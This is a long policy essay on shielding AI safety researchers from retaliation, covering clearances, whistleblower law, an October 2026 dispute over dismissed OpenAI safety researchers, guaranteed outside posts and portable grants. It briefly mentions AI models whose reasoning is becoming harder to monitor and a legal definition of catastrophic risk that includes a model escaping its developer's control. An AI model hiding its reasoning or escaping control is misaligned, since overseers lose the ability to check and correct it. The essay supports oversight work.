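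Prendergast found that an employer can get more honest reports by making pay depend less on the manager's judgement, but workers then put in less effort. Many safety researchers care about the answers to their research questions, so a project could probably base less of their pay on a manager's judgement without their working much less. Prendergast's model needs only one manager and one worker, so the problem already exists at companies with many competitors. A single project would make it worse because a worker would lose more if her manager thought badly of her.

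### Security clearances

If a government ran the project or treated it as a matter of national security, many researchers would need security clearances to see classified information. In the United States, an employer has to sponsor the application, and the clearance becomes inactive when the job ends, although a new sponsor can usually revive it within about two years. A researcher who left the only AGI project might find no other employer with a reason to sponsor her for the same work.

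The government can also revoke a clearance, as it did with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in 1954, and US courts rarely question its reasons. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of criminal convictions and past drinking problems, then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal.

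The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the board could not review the reasons for denying the clearance. The board could ask whether the job needed one, whether the Navy had followed its procedures, and whether it could have moved Egan to other work. But the majority held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that deciding whom to trust with secrets means predicting how a person will behave. It left that prediction to the executive branch unless Congress specifically provided otherwise. The standard for granting a clearance also favours refusal, because the government must find that access is clearly consistent with national security, whereas an ordinary employment dispute is decided by which side has the better evidence.

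Employees still have some ways to challenge these decisions. In *Webster v. Doe*, decided later the same year, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims. Congress has since barred agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure. An employee who suspects retaliation can appeal within the government and ask for review by an outside panel of inspectors general. If the agency finds in her favour, it can restore her position and pay up to $300,000 in compensatory damages, but the law gives her no right to challenge the merits of the decision in court.

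A researcher's secrecy obligations can also outlast her job. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, broke an agreement with the agency by publishing a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, even though the government did not claim in that case that it contained classified information. A researcher under a similar agreement would need the government's approval before publishing even a criticism that revealed no secrets.

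A private project would have less power over her in this respect. It could withdraw her access to its models, but it could not stop another employer from trusting her with secrets.

### What happens when people complain

No one has measured how the fear of dismissal affects safety researchers, because there are too few of them and their disputes are too private. Studies of other workers suggest that people complain less when they have more to lose.

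In *Why Is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Gordon Dahl and Matthew Knepper (2021) examined complaints to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Nobody can count the complaints people never made, so they looked at the share of complaints that the agency found to have merit. If fear keeps people quiet, those with weaker evidence should drop out first, and that share should rise. When North Carolina sharply cut its unemployment benefits in 2013, the share rose by more than 30 percent relative to the trend elsewhere. It also rose, though much less, during the recession that began in 2007 in the places and industries where unemployment grew most.

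In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator after their state's unemployment benefits became more generous.

These results seem to conflict with the Austrian reforms, where higher unemployment benefits barely changed pay. The likely explanation is that benefits matter to workers who seriously expect to need them, and workers may be dismissed for complaining but seldom for requesting a raise.

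Dahl and Knepper's method also hints at which warnings a project would lose. A researcher with conclusive evidence might speak up whatever the risk to her, but one with only a suspicious pattern in a few test results would be more likely to wait. Early evidence about an AI system is usually that inconclusive.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied what happened to people who did speak up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, a larger share than either auditors or the securities regulator. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the employee said the company had fired them, pressured them to quit or significantly changed their duties. Many reported having to move to another industry, and often to another town.

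That figure probably overstates the danger of an ordinary complaint. It covers people who publicly exposed serious fraud, relies partly on their own accounts, and leaves out employees whose managers listened and quietly fixed the problem. But moving to another industry is a useful measure of the harm, because a specialist in frontier AI safety would have to give up her specialty to do it, whereas an accountant would not.

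### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promises, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

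OpenAI apparently never carried out the threat, but it did not have to, because employees deciding whether to speak knew only that it could. The secrecy of the agreements also made it hard for them to learn that others had the same worry. Publicity ended the practice quickly, perhaps because OpenAI was then competing for staff who would read about it. The blogger Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that public criticism works on AI companies partly because they fear losing the good opinion of their staff and having trouble recruiting. If only one organization were building AGI, it would face little of this pressure.

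In 2024, safety researchers who left OpenAI could work elsewhere. About half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by that August, according to Fortune (2024). Jan Leike, who had publicly accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, went to Anthropic, a rival, as did John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Leike's criticism evidently did not deter Anthropic from hiring him.

### The dismissals of October 2026

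On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all been prominent in its safety work, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot follow. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

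Korbak, Balesni and Wang say they followed OpenAI's rules as they understood them. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done. He added that talking to METR was his job and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers'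 letter to the company's oversight bodies, says that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked for its removal, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking clear policies on sensitive information. It opened an investigation after The Information published an article on 1 September about a technique in its Astra model that reveals less of the model's thinking. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's security staff suspected Greenblatt of the leak and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of those messages were set to disappear. OpenAI said it had not approved the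 use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals and that its objection to Wang's conduct was not about the access itself. In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, forgave mistakes made in good faith and generally kept employment matters private.

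Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and Korbak calls disappearing messages an ordinary security precaution. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute, and it may have legal or ethical reasons not to. Zvi Mowshowitz grants this in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but he is sceptical of the company because of its record. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document.

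OpenAI's denial doesn't help its remaining staff much. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it. If OpenAI would deny retaliating either way, its denial gives an employee no reason to change her mind. The researchers' denials are similarly weak, because people who had mishandled secrets would also have reasons to deny it. An employee who cannot tell what happened may decide it is safest not to talk to outside evaluators at all.

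Korbak said the three had heard from former colleagues who said they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This is plausible, but it comes from people in dispute with the company, and few current employees have spoken publicly. Clear written rules on contact with outsiders, which the three asked for in their letter, would reduce the fear whichever account is right. Honest employees would know what they were allowed to do, and the company would find it harder to invent an offence afterwards.

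The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to keep auditors out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied abandoning its commitment. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

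It is not clear where the three have gone since. Balesni and Korbak gave their first interview to Roose and Newton (2026) on 23 October, in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*. All three have better prospects than most people in their position because each has a record that OpenAI does not control. Korbak used to work at Anthropic, Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni helped found Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. Korbak and Balesni also led a well-known 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning.

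Greenblatt's case is more encouraging. METR hired him even though OpenAI had suspected him, and OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR afterwards. But METR also had an agreement with Anthropic that gave its staff access much like an employee's, so it could have kept working on frontier systems if OpenAI had objected. If only one organization had been building AGI, METR would have had to weigh hiring him against losing access to the only frontier models.

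### Whistleblower law in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected some AI staff since January 2026. It covers employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so most safety researchers at these companies probably qualify. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

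The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through events such as a model escaping its developer's control. A researcher who reports such a risk has to prove only that she had reasonable cause to believe the danger was real. If she then shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

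However, the act covers her reports only if she makes them to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague authorized to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or private evaluators. Korbak's warnings inside OpenAI might qualify if the danger they concerned was serious and specific enough, but his conversations with METR probably would not, even though METR was investigating with the company's agreement.

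European law is broader in some respects. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since August 2026. It protects former employees, job applicants and contractors as well as current staff, and it forbids reprisals such as negative references and industry-wide blacklisting. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the law presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. She can also go public if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger or that reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation.

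The directive mainly helps people who work in Europe, and it doesn't cover dangers that break no EU rule. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a secret government project might fall outside both.

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it by December 2026. The bill would protect reports to regulators, Congress or a supervisor about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, including dangers that break no existing law. A dismissed employee could get her job back and twice her lost pay, and no employment contract could waive her rights.

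Congress could also weaken the existing protection. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately, which would override most of the main AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. It is unclear whether California's rules on retaliation would survive it.

If the federal government employed the researchers, California's law would no longer help them, but the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 might. It protects federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken the law. But it excludes the intelligence agencies and does not protect anyone who gives classified information to the public. The same researchers could therefore be fairly well protected in one government department and much less protected in another.

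### What a legal victory would be worth

Courts usually calculate back pay as what an employee would have earned minus what she earned elsewhere. Suppose the project dismisses a researcher who earned $300,000 a year, she finds work as a programmer at $250,000, and she wins her case two years later. Her back pay is $100,000, or $200,000 if the law doubles it. This may compensate her fairly for lost salary, but most of the 35 points she lost when she was dismissed could be influence and model access, which back pay doesn't cover.

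The sum would also be too small to deter the project. If it expected another critical report to delay a valuable training run by weeks, it would pay $200,000 to avoid the report. Publicity and the loss of other staff might deter it more, but a sole employer has less reason to fear that people will leave.

Cash awards can be much larger. The US securities regulator's program gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Awards seem to change behaviour. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where people who report false claims on the government can share in what it recovers, but only 14 percent in other industries. Fraud may also be easier for health-care workers to see, so the awards may not explain the whole difference.

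An award set as a percentage of the penalty would be worth much less under California's AI law, which caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation and offers no award. Even if the state paid 30 percent, a researcher would get at most $300,000 for one violation. Earning $50,000 a year less for 20 years would cost her $1 million, ignoring interest. A fixed award of several million dollars would cover the loss. If the project were publicly owned, the state or an outside fund would have to pay the award, because the government would be paying any fine on the project to itself.

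Some researchers would live on such an award and keep working on safety independently. Others might care little about the money because they wanted to keep examining the project's models, and it could not buy them that access.

Only reinstatement could give that back. It is worth little to a researcher whom three other laboratories want to hire, but it may be worth more than any realistic payment to one with no other possible employer. Even then, she would be returning to the managers who dismissed her. A court can restore her title and salary, but it would struggle to make them invite her to meetings, trust her with early results or take her reports seriously. When the two sides can no longer work together, US courts often award money instead, which is a poor substitute for someone who could not find similar work elsewhere. If she had also lost a security clearance, the *Egan* decision would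 make it very hard for a court to put her back in a job that required one.

Delay is another problem. Because a lawsuit may take years and a training run only months, the system a researcher warned about might be finished, and AI might be doing her job, before a judge ruled. US mine-safety law offers a possible model. If a miner complains that his employer fired him for reporting a danger, and the complaint is not frivolous, the Secretary of Labor must ask for his immediate reinstatement while the case continues. A similar rule at an AGI project would let the researcher keep her pay and model access during the dispute. But the project might sincerely suspect her of leaking, so she would probably have to work under supervision or on a limited set of systems until the case was decided.

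## Guaranteed positions outside the project

Reinstatement would send a researcher back to the managers who had dismissed her. Another remedy is to promise her a job elsewhere before any dispute. If she left the project, a university, foundation or government institute would have to employ her for a fixed time at an agreed salary. No AI company or government appears to have made its safety staff such a promise. Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff had a similar effect, but it came during a crisis and was possible only because Microsoft was also building AI.

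### What the contract has to settle

An outside guarantor that already had the money would be more reliable than the project itself, which would be paying people it had quarrelled with and might look for reasons to stop. The researcher would need her own contract with the guarantor, signed when she joined the project, because the guarantor could withdraw a policy just when she needed it.

The contract also has to specify what entitles a researcher to the post. If it covered only people who left over a safety concern, someone would have to judge whether each concern was sincere and serious, and a researcher with an early, inconclusive result could not be sure of passing. It would be simpler to cover anyone who had worked at the project for, say, two years, whatever their reason for leaving, and to set the pay low enough that few would leave for the money.

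The guarantee has to cover researchers who are dismissed as well as those who resign, or managers could cancel it by dismissing a researcher before she resigned. But no guarantor would want to employ somebody who had sold the project's model weights. If the project alleged misconduct and the researcher alleged retaliation, the guarantor might be unable to tell who was right. The guarantor could pay her from the day she left and end the post only if the project proved serious misconduct to an arbitrator, who could hear secret evidence in private.

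### Rights to return

Universities have long let professors work elsewhere and come back. In 1947 the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research center in Princeton, gave the art historian Erwin Panofsky a year's leave at half salary to take a visiting chair at Harvard, according to notes in the Institute's *Beatrice Stern research files, Chronological Files, Box 4, 1947*. If a professor joined an AGI project on leave, the project could not take away her right to return, because her university would be responsible for honoring it. But universities commonly limit leave to a year or two, so she might have to give up her chair before the project had built its most dangerous systems.

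US federal employees who transfer to international organizations have a longer and more precise right to return. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Detail and Transfer of Federal Employees to International Organizations*, an employee who transfers with her agency's consent can return to her old job or one of like seniority, status and pay. She must apply within 90 days of leaving the international organization, and the agency then has 30 days to take her back. The right lasts up to five years, or eight if the Secretary of State finds that an extension is in the national interest. She returns at the pay she would have reached by staying, and the agency must consider her for promotions while she is away.

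The rules cover employees who resign from the international organization and those whose job there ends "without cause", but not those it dismisses for cause. An AGI project could therefore get around a similar promise just by alleging misconduct. An agency can also refuse to let an employee transfer, and the employee cannot appeal that refusal to the Office of Personnel Management, which writes the rules.

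If the agency fails to take her back, she can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which could not review Thomas Egan's clearance. Even a strong right to appeal may be little help if the board has too few members to decide the case. From January 2017 to March 2022, this shortage kept it from ruling on appeals from its own judges' decisions.

These rules might one day apply to AI researchers directly. If governments set up an AGI consortium and the State Department designated it an international organization, staff of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could transfer to it and keep a right to return. They would probably not have that right if they joined one of the consortium's private contractors.

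Tenure protects a professor in a post she already holds. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Beatrice Stern research files, Chronological Files, Box 4, 1954* record that in January 1954 the Institute offered the mathematician Arne Beurling a professorship lasting until the July after his sixty-eighth birthday. A researcher with a post like that could criticize the project for decades. But universities grant few such posts and usually take years to decide. Most young safety researchers have neither tenure nor another permanent job to return to, so somebody would have to create new posts for them.

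### Three nuclear scientists

Physicists who fell out with nuclear-weapons programs faced some of the same problems as safety researchers at a single AGI project. Their governments controlled the work, kept it secret and had no domestic competitor. Three of the best known could take positions outside those programs.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, moved from the University of Liverpool to Los Alamos, the American atomic-bomb laboratory, in early 1944. He wanted to deter Hitler from using such a bomb, and when it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its own project, he asked to leave. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could easily refute it. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to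 tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was concern for his wife in Poland. On the way home he lost a box containing all his research notes and letters.

Liverpool put Rotblat in charge of nuclear physics, according to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*. A few years later he moved to a London hospital's medical college to work on medical uses of physics, although James Chadwick, who had led physics at Liverpool, tried hard to dissuade him (*Joseph Rotblat*). Chadwick had also headed the British scientists working on the bomb in America, so when he passed on Rotblat's request to leave the project, he knew Rotblat's value to Liverpool. Rotblat kept his career, but his departure did nothing to slow the bomb, and it could hardly influence his colleagues because he was banned from explaining it. He published his account of leaving in 1985.

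Rotblat says some colleagues also thought the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand would harm their careers. A guaranteed post might have helped them, but the reason he heard most often for staying was scientific curiosity, and others wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work. A guarantee would probably have persuaded only a few more people to leave.

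J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war, already had another job when he lost his security clearance on 29 June 1954. He had been director of the Institute for Advanced Study since 1947 and was only a part-time consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear program. According to the American Institute of Physics, his consulting contract was due to end the day after the commission's decision.

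Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study until 1966, keeping the large salary and eighteenth-century farmhouse that came with the post, according to the *Princeton Alumni Weekly*. He could still write, lecture and bring physicists to Princeton, but he had lost his role as a government adviser. Hans Bethe's memoir in the National Academy of Sciences' *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2024) lists committees on which he had advised the armed services, the Secretary of State and the White House. The Institute's *J. Robert Oppenheimer* quotes Bethe, also a physicist, as remembering him as "a changed person" after the hearing. President Johnson gave him the Atomic Energy Commission's highest award in 1963. The government annulled the decision against him in 2022, 55 years after his death.

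Oppenheimer's influence was declining before the hearing. In 1949 the committee he chaired advised against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, and President Truman overruled it. In recommending against restoring his clearance, an official wrote that the Atomic Energy Commission had used his services only three times in the previous two years and called him "far from being indispensable" (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). The official was arguing against him, but the dates he listed add up to only six days of work. The Institute for Advanced Study could protect Oppenheimer when the government no longer consulted him, but it could not make the government listen to him.

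Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and spent almost 20 years at a secret weapons center known as the Installation. After he wrote to Leonid Brezhnev in 1967 in defense of imprisoned dissidents, his managers kept him on but demoted him and cut his pay by nearly half, according to Time's *Sakharov*. The next year, his essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom appeared abroad, and the authorities banned him from all military research. In May 1969 he accepted an offer to return to theoretical physics at the Lebedev Institute in Moscow, where he had trained as a student, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility*.

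Sakharov's job at the Academy of Sciences let him attend weekly seminars, and he published six scientific papers between 1969 and 1979, according to Fainberg's *Precursor of Perestroika*. He also remained a member of the Academy, which elected people for life and paid them a stipend. But in January 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, two KGB officers stopped him on his way to a seminar, and the government exiled him to the city of Gorky without a trial. He wrote six more papers there, and 17 colleagues visited him over seven years. When the exile ended in December 1986, the Soviet parliament approved his request to return to his job at the Academy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sakharov Exile Ends; He’ll Return to Post in Moscow*.

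Positions in Liverpool, Princeton and Moscow let these men earn a living and do physics, but did not restore their influence inside a weapons program. Rotblat and Sakharov had more effect from outside. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear disarmament, and both men won the Nobel Peace Prize, though decades after the first bombs. All three were eminent and had long-standing ties to the places that employed them, so a less famous researcher would need a written promise more.

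### What a guaranteed post is worth in bargaining

In the running example, Nash's rule gave the researcher 45 of the 100 points after the rival laboratory closed, when her best alternative was worth 10 and the project's fallback was worth 20. If a guarantor then offers her a post worth 40, 40 points remain to split, and her share rises to 60. She can now get the training run stopped, which reduces the project's value by 50 points, and have 10 left for her salary.

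If outside options only set a minimum, the post doesn't raise her share, because she gets 50 with or without it. But it would still reduce what she risks by speaking up. If the project dismissed her, she would lose 10 points instead of 40. If raising a concern carries a one-in-five chance of dismissal, the post cuts her expected loss from 8 points to 2, or from 7 to 4 under Nash's rule. A guarantee that covers dismissal should therefore make it easier for her to report a danger whichever rule is right, even if it does little to make her managers act on the report.

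A better post is not always better for safety. Suppose AI systems take over some of the researcher's work, so that the project would keep 50 points without her:

| Value of her best alternative | Her share if the project keeps 20 without her | Her share if it keeps 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no guarantee) | 45 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 45 |
| 60 | 70 | No agreement; she leaves |

In the last case, she gets 60 points outside and the project keeps 50 without her. Together that is 110, more than the 100 they could share by agreeing, so both do better if she leaves. But the guarantor is paying for her post, and the project has lost someone who checked its systems. The people those systems could harm had no part in the negotiation.

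A safety researcher will leave if her guaranteed post is worth more than 100 points minus what the project would keep without her. That limit is 80 when the project would keep 20, and 50 when it would keep 50. As AI improved, a promise that gave her influence when she signed it could become a reason to leave. The guarantor could offer new recruits less attractive posts, but it could not do the same to existing staff without breaking its promise.

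Easily replaced researchers could reach this limit much sooner. In the earlier example of ten researchers with similar skills, the project lost only 2 points if one of them left. It would therefore give up at most 2 points to keep her, and she would leave for a guaranteed post worth 4. If all ten bargained together, the same posts would raise the combined value of their alternatives from 10 points to 40 and their combined share from 45 to 60, and they would stay. Without some form of collective bargaining, a guarantee may therefore lead researchers to leave instead of giving them influence.

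### The cost of 300 guarantees

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a guarantee covers 300 people. Each year 10 percent of them leave for three-year posts, and the project hires replacements. That means 30 new posts a year, and 90 at any one time from the third year on. If each post costs $500,000 a year, including salary, benefits, an office and modest computing power, the total is $45 million a year. The draft federal bill described earlier would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation more than twice as much.

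Posts that lasted a whole career would be far more expensive. If 30 people left each year for 30 years, the guarantor would eventually pay for 900 posts, at $450 million a year.

The $45 million budget would also be too small if the staff acted together. If all 300 threatened to leave at once and the guarantor could pay for only 90 posts, managers would know that 210 of them had no guaranteed post. Guaranteeing everyone a post for three years would require a reserve of $450 million. Invested at 5 percent, the reserve would earn $22.5 million a year, equal to half the scheme's ordinary annual cost. The reserve would be large for a charity, but only about a quarter of one percent of what Alphabet initially planned to invest in 2026.

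The guarantor could collect the reserve from AI companies while several of them still compete for staff. Researchers with several offers could make the guarantee a condition of joining, and a company that refused might lose them to one that agreed. After consolidation, the project would have much less reason to pay.

### Departures and abuse

One objection, suggested by Hirschman's railway customers, is that the researchers most worried about the project would be the first to take the posts, leaving more compliant colleagues in charge of safety. The guarantor could reduce this risk by requiring anyone who resigned to state her concern in writing and give managers 30 days to respond. Managers would then at least learn what was wrong, and might fix it. The guarantor could also negotiate a right to return to the project within a year, which would make leaving less final. People who left would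 still be unable to watch the systems from inside, but their departure would be a smaller loss than it seemed if fear of dismissal had kept them silent.

Managers could also abuse the guarantee. They might dismiss a critic more readily if they knew somebody else would support her. US unemployment insurance deals with a similar problem by taxing employers more when more of their former workers claim benefits. A guarantor could likewise charge the project for each departure, which would discourage dismissals and lower the project's fallback. If the charge lowered that fallback from 20 points to 10, the share of a researcher with a guaranteed post worth 40 would rise from 60 to 65 under Nash's rule. The charge might also make the project reluctant to hire people it expected to complain.

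Researchers could abuse the guarantee by joining the project briefly and then taking three years of undemanding work. Either a minimum period of service or somewhat lower pay than the project's would stop most of this. If the pay were far lower, many people could not afford to leave, which would defeat the purpose of the guarantee. Giving a few comfortable posts to people with little to complain about would probably do less harm than using a test of motives that scared off someone with a real warning.

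Skills are harder to protect. By the end of a three-year post, a researcher's skills might be too out of date for her to get a similar job, even if one existed. Sakharov returned to publishing physics after almost 20 years of weapons work, and Rotblat successfully changed fields, but physicists could learn most of what they needed from open journals and laboratories. An AI safety researcher could maintain her general skills by working on public models or helping regulators question the project, but she would need a separate agreement for research funding and access to the newest models.

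### Pressure on the guarantor

A project that wants to silence a former employee may try to influence her next employer. Lewis Strauss was president of the board of the Institute for Advanced Study when he recruited Oppenheimer to work there. In 1953 he agreed to chair the Atomic Energy Commission on condition that Oppenheimer stop consulting for it, according to Klein. The next year, while still on the Institute's board, Strauss wrote the commission's majority opinion against Oppenheimer.

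In July 1954 Herbert Maass, chairman of the Institute for Advanced Study's board, planned a meeting on whether to keep Oppenheimer as director. The mathematician Oswald Veblen sent him an angry letter of protest that appealed to academic freedom. Notes in the Institute's files record that the trustee Wilmarth Lewis believed the letter had changed Maass's mind. The faculty had already issued a joint statement of support, as Oppenheimer's secretary recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *Verna Hobson’s Interview*. Veblen defended academic freedom in Oppenheimer's case even though she named him among the three professors who caused Oppenheimer the most trouble. In October the board re-elected Oppenheimer unanimously, according to the American Physical Society's *June 29, 1954*.

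Sakharov's colleagues faced more pressure because the same state ran the weapons program, the institute and the police. Fainberg writes that Communist Party officials pressed the department to isolate him and circulated a document denouncing him, which nobody in the department signed. After his exile, the department had difficulty preventing his dismissal. It sent the physicist Vitaly Ginzburg to persuade the party's science officials to let colleagues visit him.

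In both cases the outcome depended on colleagues who were willing to resist. A guarantor could make resistance easier by barring anyone with a role in the project from its board, and by putting the money in a trust that neither the project nor the government could freeze without a court order. Several guarantors would also be harder to pressure than one. If a university gave in, a foundation or a foreign institute could take over the contract, though secrecy rules might rule out the institute.

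As the guarantor of a researcher's position, a university that never studied the project's models would be harder for the project to pressure than an evaluator such as METR, but it could offer her less of the work she was trained to do.

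## Funding that moves with the researcher

A guaranteed post leaves a researcher dependent on whoever promised it. If she had several years of her own research funding, she could take it to any university or nonprofit willing to host her, and some might compete for her.

Most research grants go to an institution rather than to the researcher. When a biologist wins a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), her university is the legal recipient. If she wants to take the grant to another university, her current university has to give it up and the NIH has to approve the transfer. Her university can instead propose another scientist to finish the work, in which case she leaves without the money.

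Few safety researchers at AI companies have grants of either kind, since the company pays for their work. A funder could award them portable grants in advance, to start the day they left. Portable grants could also help university researchers who study the project's systems, because these researchers could take their funding elsewhere if the project pressured their employer.

### Grants that follow a person

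The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research, gives early-career scientists up to €1.5 million over five years. The money goes to a host institution, which must sign an agreement giving the scientist control over her budget, team and publications. If she wants to move, the host must let the grant go with her, provided she can still do the project at the new institution and the ERC's agency approves. The host then transfers the unspent money and, normally, any equipment it bought only for her project. About €300,000 of a full grant goes toward the host's overheads, which gives other universities a reason to recruit her.

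The new host must be in the EU or in a country that has joined the EU's research program. In 2022, when Britain's membership was in doubt, the ERC told recent winners there to move to an eligible country or give up their grants. Fewer than one in five moved. Most of the others stayed in Britain with replacement funding from the British government. The episode suggests that people with families and laboratories seldom move if they can get similar funding at home. A researcher can also lose a portable grant because of a dispute between governments.

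The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, supports "people, not projects". It employs its investigators directly, while they keep their laboratories and faculty posts at universities. An appointment lasts seven years and can be renewed. Those made in 2024 were worth about $11 million each. When the chemist Carolyn Bertozzi moved from Berkeley to Stanford in 2015, she remained an HHMI investigator. But if HHMI declines to renew an appointment, the scientist has to find other money for the laboratory.

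*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, provides the best-known evidence on this kind of support. It compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. The prize-winners relied mainly on NIH grants, which ran for a few years, paid for specified projects and were hard to renew after a failure. HHMI appointments then lasted five years and were usually renewed at least once, and scientists HHMI did not renew received a further period of reduced funding. The study gave more weight to prize-winners whose earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI scientists, then compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments.

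HHMI's support increased a scientist's publications by an estimated 39 percent, and publications among the most-cited 1 percent by an estimated 96 percent. HHMI scientists also produced 35 percent more articles that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. One would expect more hits and more flops from scientists who had started taking bigger risks.

This study tests long funding that tolerates failure. It does not test portability, since scientists in both groups could change universities. Nor does it test independence, since nobody measured whether HHMI's scientists were more willing to criticize a powerful institution. HHMI also gave its scientists more money, and its selectors may have noticed promise that did not show in the scientists' records. The study supports long grants for AI safety. A researcher may spend two years following up a suspicious pattern in a few test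 results and find that it meant nothing, and a funder that punished such failures would discourage her from looking.

### Who pays for safety research outside the companies

The money comes from foundations, governments, AI companies and people who own shares in those companies, and these sources overlap a good deal.

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest foundation in the field. It mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another large donor. Both men made their fortunes outside AI, but Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021 and Moskovitz also invested.

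Governments fund safety research through their own institutes and grants. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside researchers. Its backers included the Canadian government, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud-computing business and Anthropic, so even a government's fund can contain company money.

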